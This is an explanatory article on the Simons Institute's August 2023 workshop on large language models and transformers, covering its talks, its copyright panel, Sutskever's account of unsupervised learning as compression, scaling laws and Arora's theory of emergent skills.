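# The Simons Institute's August 2023 workshop on large language models and transformers

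## What the workshop was, who spoke, and how it was received

The Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, held a workshop called "Large Language Models and Transformers" from 14 to 18 August 2023. The Institute's field is theoretical computer science, the mathematical study of what computers can do and what resources they need to do it, and most of its visitors prove theorems about algorithms. This workshop also included language researchers, cognitive scientists, a law professor and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Umesh Vazirani, a Berkeley computer scientist who works mainly on quantum computing, organised and hosted it.

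Five months before the workshop, OpenAI had released GPT-4, then the strongest language model available to the public, and had disclosed almost nothing about its size, design or training data. GPT-4 could write working programs and pass professional examinations, and nobody had a theory that predicted these abilities.

### Language models in brief

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each token that could come next in a text, based on the text so far. Tokens are words or parts of words. After "The capital of France is", a good model gives most of the probability to "Paris" and divides the rest among tens of thousands of other tokens. To produce text, a computer picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

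Multiplying the probabilities token by token gives the probability of a whole text, where the bar means "given":

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts a language model's weights, the numbers inside it, to make real text more probable. This reduces the training loss, a measure of error equal to the average of −log₂ P over the tokens of the training text, where P is the probability the model gave each token. The loss is in bits per token, or in nats if natural logarithms are used. A token given a probability of 1/2 has a loss of one bit, and a token given 1/8 has a loss of three. The text needs no labels because the next token is the right answer. Learning from unlabeled data is called unsupervised learning.

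The transformer is the neural network design behind current large language models. At each position in a text, it computes how much each earlier token matters and mixes in information from those tokens in proportion, then repeats this through many layers. Much of the week was about why a model trained only to predict the next token can translate, do arithmetic and write programs, even though nothing in the design is specific to those tasks.

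### Five days of talks

The workshop had 24 long talks, two panel discussions and a Friday afternoon of short talks. Igor Carron, whose company LightOn builds language models, reprinted the full programme on his blog, Nuit Blanche (2023), and the Institute put the recordings online. Six of the 24 main speakers came from Microsoft, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, counting Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist who was at OpenAI on leave from the University of Texas.

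Monday's talks were mostly about what the models could do. Yin Tat Lee of Microsoft Research opened with "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", on his group's experiments with GPT-4. Yejin Choi of the University of Washington, who studies common-sense reasoning in machines, spoke next, followed by Christopher Manning of Stanford on making models more reliable. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, closed the day's talks with "An Observation on Generalization", in which he explained unsupervised learning as compression.

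Scaling took up much of Tuesday. A scaling law is a formula relating a model's loss to its size, data and the computing power used to train it. Yasaman Bahri of Google DeepMind spoke on where such laws come from, and Sasha Rush of Cornell on what to do when data run short. Two days after the workshop, Bob Carpenter wrote in *Report on the large language model meeting at Berkeley* that developers can use the laws to decide how large a model to build and how much data to use with a given amount of computing power, and that the laws gave companies the incentive to invest hundreds of millions of dollars. Sanjeev Arora of Princeton then offered a theory of emergence, the appearance in larger models of abilities that smaller ones lack. Colin Raffel, of the University of North Carolina and the company Hugging Face, argued for an ecosystem of specialised models in place of a single giant one.

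Several speakers discussed how to interpret what happens inside neural networks. Miles Cranmer of the Flatiron Institute talked about distilling a network's behaviour into symbolic formulas, and Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion about locating particular functions within a language model. Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, connected interpretability with safety and wanted a formal account of what it means to explain a network's behaviour. Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind asked whether models trained to be harmless stay harmless when someone designs an input to defeat the training. Aaronson described a watermark, a hidden statistical signal in generated text.

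Thursday's speakers turned to meaning and cognition. Steven Piantadosi of Berkeley discussed what "meaning" is in a system trained on text. Josh Tenenbaum of MIT spoke about the step from models of words to models of the world, and Jitendra Malik of Berkeley spoke about robots, for which language is not enough.

On Friday, Gregory Valiant and Surya Ganguli, both of Stanford, spoke about in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input. For example, a capable model given "notre: our, oui:" continues with "yes", without any change to its weights. Carpenter disliked the name. He thought the model was conditioning, in the statistical sense, on its input, and that the interesting question was how good the resulting predictions could get.

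In a short talk on Friday, Nayoung Lee, a doctoral student at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, showed that the order of tokens can matter a great deal. Language models of the time were poor at arithmetic, but small transformers that Lee trained to write their answers with the last digit first did it very well. A model that writes the leading digit first must already have worked out every carry, while one that starts from the units, as people do on paper, needs only one small step at a time.

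### The panels, and the law of training data

Alexei Efros, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley, moderated a 45-minute panel on Monday, right after the talks. The printed programme doesn't list the panellists, but a commenter called "starspawn0", who watched the recording, described the discussion under Aaronson's blog post *Palate cleanser*. According to the commenter, the panellists were Sutskever, Arora, Manning, Choi and Lee. Efros asked whether developers were running out of data, and the answers were mixed. Choi asked about synthetic data, meaning text that models generate. Sutskever avoided saying much on either topic because his work at OpenAI limited what he could say.

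The panel was livelier on whether language models "just interpolate" between pieces of text they have seen. Arora asked what that would mean, and starspawn0 added an example of why the word is so uninformative. Starting from x = 1/2, repeatedly applying either f(x) = 4x(1 − x) or g(x) = x² gives values that go to 0. The average of the two functions, h(x) = 2x − 1.5x², is a simple interpolation, yet applying it repeatedly from the same start gives values that go to 2/3. This is only an analogy, but it shows that a process can blend two known ones at every step and still reach a result that neither of them reaches.

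Efros also asked whether transformers are merely n-gram models, an older technique that predicts the next word by looking up the last few words in a table of counts. Sutskever flatly rejected this, answering that a transformer is a computer that can execute algorithms and that an n-gram table imitating one would have to grow exponentially with n. The arithmetic supports him, since with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a table covering every possible run of ten tokens needs about 10⁴⁷ rows. This rules out a literal lookup table but leaves open which algorithms a trained transformer has learned, the question the interpretability speakers were trying to answer.

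On Wednesday morning the subject was law. Pamela Samuelson, a Berkeley professor and, as Lawfare introduced her, one of the pioneers in the study of digital copyright, gave a talk called "Large Language Models Meet Copyright Law". According to Carpenter, she explained how the law separates artistic expression from function, why it therefore treats program code differently from other works, and what the first lawsuits against AI companies rested on. Less than three weeks earlier she had covered similar ground at GenLaw, a meeting of legal scholars and machine learning researchers, and the notes that James Grimmelmann published as *GenLaw* preserve her framework. She divided the field into three questions:

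- When does copying works for use as training data infringe copyright?
- When is a model's output an infringing derivative of a work in its training data?
- When is it illegal to remove or alter copyright management information, such as an author's name or a copyright notice?

At GenLaw she left the topic of training to Mark Lemley, a law professor who was also representing an AI company in one of the lawsuits. He argued that training is fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying when it serves a valuable purpose or does not harm the owner's market. His closest precedent was Google Book Search, in which Google scanned millions of books but showed readers only snippets. He conceded that the defence would weaken if a real market in training licences developed.

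Samuelson thought most outputs would not infringe copyright. Copyright protects particular expression rather than ideas, and few outputs come close enough to any one work. The complaint against GitHub alleged that 1% of outputs from Copilot, its code-writing tool, contained code that matched the training data. If an output did infringe, she considered the user who requested it the direct infringer and thought the company might be indirectly liable. The rule on copyright information seemed minor by comparison, except for the potential damages. The law sets a minimum of $2,500 per violation, so 400,000 violations would come to $1 billion.

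American courts have since answered some of these questions. Two federal judges in California held in June 2025 that it was fair use to train generative models that do not substantially reproduce the works, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation*. Neither developer won completely, and one of them, Anthropic, settled its case for $1.5 billion, which the court approved in July 2026, as Mills (2026) reported in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*. In September 2026 a federal appeals court found no fair use in a case with different facts. ROSS Intelligence had used Westlaw's case summaries to train a rival legal search tool, which Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) noted in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* generated no new text. Another appeals court ruled on copyright information that month. Judge Miller's opinion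 in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026) held that Copilot does not "remove or alter" the information when it writes new code that never carried it. The programmers had also objected to what happened to their code as it was prepared for training, but the court held that they had forfeited that argument and did not decide it. Whether training is fair use in general remains open, and CCIA's *AI and Copyrights* (2026), an industry group's commentary, points to the combined suits against OpenAI as the best chance of an answer.

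After Samuelson's talk, Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner, moderated the week's second panel, also 45 minutes long. The programme doesn't list the panellists. One commenter on Aaronson's blog found Samuelson's talk very informative but noticed that nobody in the discussion had asked whether a model's weights are themselves subject to copyright.

### What attendees made of it

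The fullest account of the week is by Carpenter, a statistician with a background in linguistics and cognitive science who also gave one of Friday's short talks. He urged everyone to watch Samuelson's lecture, which was his highlight of the event, and Piantadosi's, for its argument that ChatGPT is more than a "stochastic parrot", a dismissive term for a system that strings words together without meaning anything by them. Sutskever's talk was the only one so full that people had to stand.

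He had never been to an event with so many interruptions. Samuelson handled what he called a "rather unruly crowd" very well, but Arora had a harder time. Arora reported asking models to combine five skills drawn at random from a long list, and the audience kept interrupting because he did not define "skill". According to starspawn0's description of the recording, one listener objected that text on the internet does not contain skills in random combinations. Arora replied more than once that this did not matter, since he had chosen the combinations himself, but the objector was not satisfied. The dispute mattered because a test of new ability depends on having good reason to think the model has not already seen the answer.

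Carpenter also thought that Lee's opening talk and the others that probed GPT's abilities showed the need for much better evaluation methods. Lee's group had treated GPT-4 as a black box, and the model kept changing while they studied it. Readers of Aaronson's blog were meanwhile arguing over an example of the evaluation problem. GPT-4 reportedly did well on programming-contest problems from before its training data ended and badly on later ones. One reader, starspawn0, thought the earlier problems had probably been in the training data, though GPT-4's poor results on hard new problems did not prove that it could solve nothing new.

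Aaronson wrote more briefly, calling the workshop "excellent" and recommending Sutskever's talk along with many others, "from theoretical to empirical to philosophical to legal". Vazirani had been Aaronson's doctoral adviser, and both Aaronson and Carpenter had been on the programme, so neither was a detached reviewer. That makes Carpenter's complaints about the crowd and about evaluation more credible.

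### The programme of 2024–25

The Institute returned to the subject with a special year of the same name. Surya Ganguli's *On large language models and transformers* (2024), a lecture from the perspectives of physics, neuroscience and theory, was part of its introductory boot camp in September 2024. For the spring, the Institute partnered with IVADO, an AI research consortium in Montreal. IVADO's announcement, *Large Language Models and Transformers*, does not present the year as a sequel to the 2023 workshop, but many of the same people ran it, including Vazirani, Goldwasser, Choi and Rush.

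The spring term had three workshops. Choi, Vazirani, Ganguli, Malik and Piantadosi organised the first, in February 2025, where researchers compared language models with human minds and brains. Rush chaired the second, on the future of language models, where one speaker argued that transformers can learn compositional functions, which are built by chaining simpler functions together.

The third, from 14 to 18 April, was about safety, which in 2023 had been the main subject of only a few talks. IVADO's *Safety-Guaranteed LLMs* gave it a futuristic premise, which was how to ensure that a superintelligent language model remains safe and aligned with human beings. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute asked whether human oversight, extended to keep pace with more capable systems, could ever yield a guarantee. Ethan Perez of Anthropic spoke on using monitors to control AI systems that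 their developers do not trust, and Goldwasser on what the theory of cryptography can contribute. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety spoke on measuring capabilities and hazards, which was close to what Carpenter had asked for. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, Christiano's organisation in 2023, gave the last talk of the week, on deriving probabilistic safety guarantees from a model's internal workings.

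## Sutskever's talk: unsupervised learning as compression

Sutskever opened by saying he could not discuss much of OpenAI's technical work. He had recently moved all his research to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, but had no results to show yet. So he presented ideas from 2016 that had shaped how he thought about unsupervised learning.

Carpenter called the talk "adversarial". He complained that Sutskever had ruled out language models as a topic and then spent an hour on probability, compression and Kolmogorov complexity. The Decoder's news report, *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning*, was more favourable and presented the ideas as fundamental to how OpenAI builds its models. Carpenter's frustration is understandable, but the talk did bear on language models, since next-token training is unsupervised learning and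 Sutskever was offering a reason why it works.

### The guarantee that supervised learning has

In supervised learning every training example comes with the right answer, such as a photograph labeled "cat". Sutskever started here because mathematicians can prove when it must succeed. Suppose an algorithm picks a function from a finite set F after seeing |S| training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in F satisfies

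test error − training error ≤ √((log|F| + log(1/δ)) / |S|)

The proof takes three lines. For any one function, the chance that its training error is more than t below its test error is at most exp(−|S|t²). The chance that this happens for at least one function in F is therefore at most |F| exp(−|S|t²). Setting this expression equal to δ and solving for t gives the bound.

For example, if 1,000 bits are enough to specify a function, F has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ members. With 100,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the gap is at most about 0.084, so a function that gets 5% of the training examples wrong will get at most about 13.4% of new ones wrong. The new examples must come from the same distribution as the training examples.

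Textbooks often replace log|F| with the VC dimension, a measure of flexibility that also works for infinite sets of functions. Sutskever thought its only purpose was to handle parameters with infinite precision, which no computer has. According to the notes *Ilya Sutskever*, someone in the question period brought up a 2007 result on learning quantum states, where the VC dimension is exponentially smaller than log|F|. He conceded that the VC dimension was essential in that case.

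Unsupervised learning has no such guarantee. Developers train a model to do one thing, such as predicting the next word, and hope that it becomes good at another, such as answering questions. The bound above doesn't explain why the first should help with the second. It can't help when the data are uniform noise, because they contain nothing to learn.

Sutskever knew of one kind of unsupervised learning that has to work, which he had come upon in 2015. Given English text X and French text Y, with no sentences paired as translations, the goal is to find a function f such that f(X) has the same distribution as Y. Long sentences have so much structure that very few functions pass this test, and one that does is probably close to translation. Codebreakers use the same idea when they solve a simple letter cipher by matching letter frequencies. The method depends on structure in the data. If X and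 Y are both sequences of fair coin flips, swapping heads and tails matches the distributions just as well as leaving them alone. Sutskever also admitted that real machine learning problems rarely involve matching two datasets in this way.

### Compressing two datasets together

His general answer was compression. A compressor rewrites data in fewer bits so that another program can recover the original exactly. Any language model can be used as a compressor, because arithmetic coding can store a text in about −log₂ P bits, where P is the probability the model assigns to the text. This is the model's total training loss on that text, so a model with a lower loss compresses better.

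Now take two datasets, X and Y, and a very good compressor C. Compressing them together should take no more space than compressing them separately:

|C(X, Y)| ≤ |C(X)| + |C(Y)|

Suppose X compresses to 900 bits, Y to 300, and the two together to 1,000. The compressor has saved 200 bits by using patterns that X and Y share. If X is a pile of unlabeled data and Y is the task of interest, the saving measures how much X helps with Y. Distribution matching becomes a special case, because a good enough compressor would find and use a simple function that turns English into French to save space. Everyday compressors are far from good enough. A typical zip program looks back only 32 kilobytes, so it would miss a pattern from the start of a long file.

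Sutskever then defined success in terms of regret, which is how much worse a method does than the best alternative. A learner with low regret has gained nearly all the benefit from X that any learner could. X may still turn out to be useless, but in that case no other learner could have benefited from it either.

### The ideal compressor

The best possible compressor would replace the data with the shortest program that outputs them. The length of that program is the Kolmogorov complexity, K(X), and for any computable compressor C

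K(X) ≤ |C(X)| + K(C) + O(1)

Here K(C) is the length of the shortest program for C, and O(1) is a constant that does not depend on X. The proof is a simulation argument. A program that contains C's code and the compressed file can decompress the file and output X, so the shortest program that outputs X cannot be longer than this one. If C compresses X to 900 bits and C's code takes 200 bits, then K(X) is at most 1,100 bits plus the constant.

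Nobody can compute K(X) in general. That would require trying every shorter program, and there is no general way to tell which programs will ever finish.

The same argument works when the program for Y can read X, which here is a whole dataset rather than a single example. K(Y|X) is the length of the shortest such program, and it is at most |C(Y|X)| + K(C) + O(1) for every computable compressor C. Sutskever called K(Y|X) the solution to unsupervised learning, though an uncomputable one, because the shortest program extracts everything from X that could help produce Y.

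The guarantee is weaker when Y is small. A rival method with a lot of knowledge about the task built into its code has a large K(C), and that term can exceed the total number of bits that could be saved.

There was also a practical problem. Developers could train a network on a huge dataset, but they had no good way to let it consult the whole dataset while it worked on Y. Sutskever got around this with a standard theorem, whose proof he skipped:

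K(X, Y) = K(X) + K(Y|X), up to a logarithmic term

If the invented figures above came from an ideal compressor, the joint 1,000 bits would consist of 900 for X and 100 for Y given X, compared with 300 for Y alone. So compressing all the data together is enough. This closely resembles maximum likelihood training, the usual way to train a language model, where adding another dataset adds more terms to the total loss. The full compressed size would also include the bits needed to describe the model's weights.

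A blog post called *A Theory of Unsupervised Learning* gives an example. Let X be a large collection of unlabeled photographs and Y a smaller labeled set. A program that can read X needs to contain only short code for training a network on X, the weights of a small classifier to put on top, and a list of corrections for the classifier's mistakes. Without X, the program would have to include the weights of an entire deep network. The post also points out the theory's most notable limitation, that it ignores running time.

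### Neural networks as a search over programs

In the last step of his argument, Sutskever connected the ideal compressor with real networks. A neural network is a circuit, which is a small computer with a fixed amount of memory and a fixed number of steps. Gradient descent trains it by adjusting the weights a little at a time to reduce the loss. Sutskever described this as a search over the programs that the network can run. Larger networks can run more programs, so they should come closer to the ideal compressor and have less regret. He suggested that this may be why larger networks work better.

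He used the simulation argument again to explain why researchers struggle to invent better network designs. An old design can usually simulate a new one easily. The transformer was an exception because the recurrent networks before it had to store everything they had processed in a small internal state.

This step is an analogy, and Sutskever agreed in the question period that it does not apply everywhere. He thought the biggest difference was that the ideal compressor searches every program afresh, while gradient descent makes small changes to what it has already found. Features a network learns early tend to persist, so the order of the training data matters, unlike in an ideal search.

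### The evidence from images

GPT models were not a good test of the theory because, as Sutskever pointed out, one can explain their behaviour without compression. A model that has learned what usually follows what on the internet will continue a pattern in its input. He turned instead to Image GPT, which he and his colleagues at OpenAI had built in 2020. They converted each image to a sequence of pixels and trained a transformer to predict the next pixel. To find out what the model had learned, they used a linear probe, which is a linear classifier fitted to the network's internal activity.

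The better a model predicted pixels, the more accurate the probe was on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. Sutskever also mentioned an accuracy of 99% on CIFAR-10. This came from fine-tuning, in which further training on labeled images adjusts the whole network, although the notes on his talk suggest it came from a linear probe. The Image GPT paper gives 99.0% for fine-tuning and 96.3% for the linear probe. The lower figure is the better measure of what the network learned without labels. On ImageNet, a larger and harder set, a model with six billion parameters nearly matched the best unsupervised methods of the time, using images of only 64 × 64 pixels.

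These results fit the theory, but they can't confirm much of it. Kolmogorov complexity measures the length of a whole program, and the theory gives no reason to expect that a linear classifier could extract the useful information inside a network. Sutskever raised this problem himself and had no answer.

He had also noticed that next-pixel models did better on linear probes than models trained like BERT, an earlier Google language model that fills in missing words. He guessed that this was because filling a gap is often easy, with clues on both sides, while predicting the next pixel sometimes requires understanding the whole image so far.

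### Which compressors make good predictors

Sutskever told his audience that compressors and predictors correspond one to one, but the claim needs a condition. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, proved that next-token predictors are equivalent to monotone compressors, whose compressed outputs keep the alphabetical order of the original texts. An efficient predictor can be converted into an efficient monotone compressor that needs at most two more bits per text on average, and the reverse conversion adds no bits.

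The equivalence fails for other compressors if one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most cryptographers believe they exist. One counterexample uses texts that begin with a long scrambled string and end with the short key that generated it. A compressor can read the whole text and store only the key, but a next-token predictor has to predict the scrambled string before it reaches the key, and no efficient predictor can tell that string from random noise.

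This explains why language models make excellent compressors, while attempts to build language models from ordinary compressors gave poor results. The step from prediction to compression, which Sutskever needed most, still holds. But his suggestion that larger networks come ever closer to the ideal compressor is true only up to a point, because the shortest program for one of these texts is hardly longer than the key, and no efficient next-token predictor can compress the text to near that length.

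### Compression and ability

If the theory is right, models that compress text better should also perform better on tasks. Huang, Zhang and colleagues tested this on 31 public models and 12 benchmarks in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024). They measured how many bits per character each model needed to encode web pages, code and mathematics papers recent enough that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. The correlation between bits per character and average benchmark score was about −0.95 in each of the three areas tested (general knowledge, coding and mathematics) and −0.93 overall. It is negative because fewer bits mean better compression.

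The relationship was much weaker when the text did not match the task, for example between compression of web pages and scores in mathematics. One would expect this from Sutskever's argument, since X helps with Y only through the patterns they share. But the study covered only well-trained models that had not yet been fine-tuned, and it could not show that compression causes ability, since models with more computing power and better data tend to improve at both.

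The straight-line relationship did not hold for code. In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025), Xuyang, Luo and colleagues repeated the earlier comparison with newer code models and found no clear correlation. They suspected that the tests were too narrow and that some models had been trained to do well on them, so they added more programming languages and tasks, such as repairing and explaining code, and gave every model the same brief training in how to format its answers. They then found a correlation of −0.956, but with the logarithm of the score, so each bit saved multiplies the score by about the same factor instead of adding the same number of points. This can't continue indefinitely, because no score can exceed 100%. The link between compression and ability looks strong in both studies, but its exact shape depends on the models and tests chosen.

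### Do language models favour short programs?

The theory's ideal learner is closely related to Solomonoff induction, which predicts by averaging over all the programs that could have produced the data so far. Each additional bit in a program's length halves its weight. Whether language models approximate Solomonoff induction is disputed.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, argue that next-token training alone does not produce such a learner. The loss is lowest when a model reproduces the distribution of its training data, and it does not give shorter programs more weight. They accept that a network could learn to favor shorter programs, but something other than the loss would have to cause this.

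They also tested 26 versions of language models, with up to 35 billion parameters, on sequences of digits generated by simple programs. A predictor that gives a tenth of its weight to a basic method can never fall more than log₂ 10 (about 3.32) bits behind that method. The basic method here predicts each digit from how often it has already appeared. After 24 digits, the best model was 4.5 bits behind it, the median model was 36.5 bits behind, and the worst was 128 bits behind.

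However, the choice of a tenth is arbitrary. Over longer sequences, the three best models levelled off at 7 to 13 bits behind the basic method. A true mixture would do the same if it gave that method a weight between about 1/130 and 1/8,000. Other models kept falling further behind, which is harder to reconcile with Solomonoff induction. We can't infer much about the largest models from these results.

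In a second experiment, Zenil and his co-authors tested how well several methods could predict the next 64 bits of a sequence from its first 16. A small transformer got 54.4% right, hardly better than guessing. Averaging over all the programs that fit the first 16 bits, with more weight on shorter ones, got 65.4%. Giving every program the same weight got 74.8%, so the preference for short programs did not explain the improvement over the transformer. A classical compression method had a far lower next-bit loss than the transformer but got only 53.8% right. This is a small counterexample to the idea that better compression brings better generalisation, although a transformer trained on 16 bits is very different from a large language model.

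The opposing case starts from the fact that data alone never determine a prediction. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give the example of an unknown function that maps the whole numbers from 0 to 18 to values in the same range, with observations f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. The obvious guess, f(x) = x, gives f(0) = 0, but the remainder of x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 after division by 19 also fits the observations and gives f(0) = 9. For each possible value of f(0), the same number of functions fit the observations. Any learner that does better than chance must therefore prefer some functions from the start. Past experience can't justify that preference, because using past problems to learn which functions to expect also requires an initial preference.

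They propose preferring programs that are short given everything the learner already knows. They prove that, up to a fixed constant, another predictor can beat the resulting predictor only to the extent that its code contains information about the data that the learner lacked. This fixes the weakness in Sutskever's guarantee when Y is small, because a rival's built-in knowledge no longer makes the bound useless if the learner has the same knowledge or if that knowledge is unrelated to the data.

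The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Ebtekar and his co-authors describe the best possible learner, and they call their evidence that current AI systems resemble it preliminary. Zenil's group is right that the training loss does not guarantee that they do. If networks do favour short programs, the cause must lie in their design, their data or the way gradient descent searches. Sutskever supported this step only by analogy.

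### Sutskever's later view

By November 2025 Sutskever had left OpenAI and was running his own company, SSI. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that month, he said models generalise "dramatically worse than people", according to TeamDay's summary, *Ilya Sutskever on Why Models Still Can't Generalize Like Humans*. He compared them to students who have trained for one kind of competition and lack broader judgement, whereas a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours.

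This is a marked change of emphasis from 2023, when he suggested that larger networks come closer to getting everything out of their data. If people learn more from far less data, current networks still have a lot of regret. Evolution may give people a head start in seeing and moving, by equipping them with knowledge that a network has to learn from scratch. But Sutskever pointed out that people also learn mathematics and programming faster and more robustly than models do, and evolution did not prepare anyone for those.

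## Talks on what language models can do and why abilities emerge

The workshop's first two talks gave very different impressions of GPT-4. Yin Tat Lee presented the experiments in "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", which he, Sébastien Bubeck and other Microsoft researchers had posted in March 2023. In these experiments, GPT-4 wrote a proof, with every line rhyming, that there are infinitely many primes, and graphics code that drew a recognisable unicorn. The researchers did not know what was in the training data, so they chose odd tasks that the model was unlikely to have seen. They concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early and incomplete form of general intelligence. Because the model kept changing, other researchers could not repeat the experiments on the same system.

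Yejin Choi then gave a talk titled *Possible Impossibilities and Impossible Possibilities*. In a talk with the same title that November, she explained that "possible impossibilities" meant fundamental limits of transformers, if there are any, and "impossible possibilities" meant ways forward that do not rely on scale (Choi, 2023).

Multiplication was her main example of a possible limit that summer. Choi, in *2050*, a conference talk on the same theme in June, asked whether "sparks of AGI (i.e., GPT4)" could do it. GPT-4 gave 999 × 867 as 824,133, but the answer is 866,133. Five worked examples of three-digit multiplication in the prompt helped with problems of that size and hardly at all with larger ones:

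| Digits in each number | GPT-4, question only | GPT-4, with worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59% | 92% |
| 4 | 4% | 4% |
| 5 | 0% | 2% |

To find the cause, Choi's group had drawn each calculation as a graph of partial results, with arrows showing which results each step needs (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023, *Faith and Fate*). The group then trained GPT-3 on fully worked solutions to small problems, up to three digits by two. The model solved 96% of new problems of those sizes but none of the larger ones. Correct answers were much more likely when large parts of the graph had already appeared in training, so they concluded that the model was matching familiar fragments and had not learned the method. Some digits are also easy to get without the method. For example, the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. GPT-4's wrong answer above has the correct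 first digit and last three digits.

They also argued that errors accumulate. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will get a 100-step calculation right only about 37% of the time.

After the workshop, Carpenter (2023), in *ChatGPT (4) can do 3-digit multiplication*, tried to teach GPT-4 multiplication the way one might teach a person. He succeeded with three digits and failed with four, but pointed out that the failure showed only that his prompt didn't work. The same caution applies to Choi's results, which come from particular models and training methods. Another speaker at the workshop avoided the problem by letting GPT call a calculator. Choi's answer was that common sense also requires combining many steps, and no similar tool exists for that.

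By December 2024 the argument had moved to much harder mathematics. In a debate at the Simons Institute, Bubeck, by then at OpenAI, argued that the current way of scaling models was enough to produce the new proof techniques that major conjectures such as P ≠ NP require, and Tom McCoy of Yale argued that it was not (Bubeck and McCoy 2024, *Debate*). P versus NP is still open, but AI has since solved other famous problems, so models' performance on long multiplication in 2023 was a poor guide to what later systems could do.

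Choi's "impossible possibilities" included a way to get good results from small models. Her group used GPT-2, a much weaker predecessor of GPT-3, to generate a large pool of sentence pairs. They filtered these to keep only pairs in which one sentence was a faithful summary or paraphrase of the other, then trained a 770-million-parameter model on them. Human judges preferred its summaries to those of GPT-3, which was 200 times larger. The task, summarising single sentences, was narrow, but the result showed that carefully selected data can sometimes make up for size. In *The Enigma of LLMs*, Choi (2024) described the reactions to her views as divisive and called for a "science of LLMs" to complement the engineering.

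### Scaling laws and repeated data

The best-known scaling law describes DeepMind's Chinchilla models, and Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, give it as

L(N, D) = 1.61 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D the number of training tokens. The constants hold only for one design and training method. The first term, 1.61, is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because people could continue most texts in several ways. The other two terms are the excess loss, which shrinks as the model and its training data grow.

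For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 1.86, of which 0.25 is excess. With ten times as many parameters and tokens, the loss falls only 7%, to about 1.73, but the excess halves.

Yasaman Bahri, who spoke about the origins of scaling laws, had proposed an explanation with her colleagues in 2021. In the simplest case, a model of fixed size is trained on more and more data, random noise averages out, and the gap between the loss and its limit shrinks in proportion to 1/D, where D is the amount of data. The exponents are smaller when the model is large enough that only the density of the data matters. Predictions then improve as new examples fill the gaps between known ones. Halving the distance between neighbours takes 16 times as many examples in four dimensions and 1,024 times as many in ten. If language varies in many independent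 ways, one would expect a small exponent such as 0.28.

Sasha Rush asked what happens when new text runs out. He and his colleagues trained about 400 models, with up to nine billion parameters and 900 billion tokens, and varied how often each model saw the same data. Up to four passes over the data were almost as good as the same amount of new text. They fitted a formula in which U unique tokens, repeated R times after the first pass, are worth

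U × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−R/15.4))]

new tokens. Four passes are therefore worth about 3.7 passes' worth of new text and 16 passes about 10.6, while no number of passes is worth more than 16.4. Repetition can delay a shortage of data, but eventually more computing power brings almost no benefit.

### Arora's theory of skills

A scaling law predicts a model's loss but not what the model will be able to do. Sanjeev Arora tried to connect loss to abilities. His theory with Anirudh Goyal of Google DeepMind treats language as a graph with pieces of text on one side and skills, such as working out what a pronoun refers to, on the other. A line connects each text to each skill needed to understand it. In the simplest version, every text requires exactly k skills, drawn independently at random.

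Arora and Goyal treat multiple-choice questions as tests of whether a model understands a text. Their example is a sentence by the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." A person knows that "they" means the councilmen. A model that gives each reading a probability of one half has a loss of one bit on the question, all of it excess. Arora and Goyal assume that a model's average loss on such questions closely tracks its excess loss on ordinary text, so a fall in excess loss means fewer misunderstandings.

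Suppose the model makes serious mistakes on a fraction θ of texts. These mistakes need not be spread evenly over the skills, and nobody knows where they will fall. But every text that needs one difficult skill also needs k − 1 others chosen at random, so the mistakes can't be concentrated on a large share of the skills at once. Arora and Goyal prove that, wherever the mistakes fall, at least a fraction 1 − α of the skills have an error rate of at most βθ, provided that

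H(θ) < kθ × [αβ log β + (1 − αβ) log((1 − αβ)/(1 − α))]

where H(θ) = −θ log θ − (1 − θ) log(1 − θ). The left side measures how many different sets of texts the mistakes could occupy. The right side measures how unlikely it is that any one such set takes in far more than its share of the texts for a given group of skills. When the right side is larger, almost certainly no bad arrangement exists.

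For example, suppose each text requires eight skills. If the model fails on 10% of texts, at least 80% of the skills have an error rate of at most about 31%. If it fails on 5%, that limit drops to about 17%.

The argument extends easily to combinations of skills. If texts are joined at random in pairs, each double text needs 2k skills, which can be treated as k random pairs. A double text contains a mistake at most twice as often as a single one. So if the loss halves, the error rate for double texts is no higher than the old rate for single texts, and the same theorem applies with pairs of skills in place of single ones.

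When the loss falls from δ to δ/k′, the guarantee for combinations of k′ skills is the same as the earlier guarantee for single skills. Under the Chinchilla law, the excess loss halves when parameters and data both grow tenfold. A model that was competent at single skills will then be competent at pairs, and after another tenfold increase at groups of four, up to the number of skills in a text. Arora (2023), in *Emergence of Complex Skills in LLMs*, summarized this as a doubling of the number of skills a model can combine with each tenfold scaling. Each tenfold increase in both parameters and data takes about a hundred times the computing power. The result is a lower bound, so real models could improve faster.

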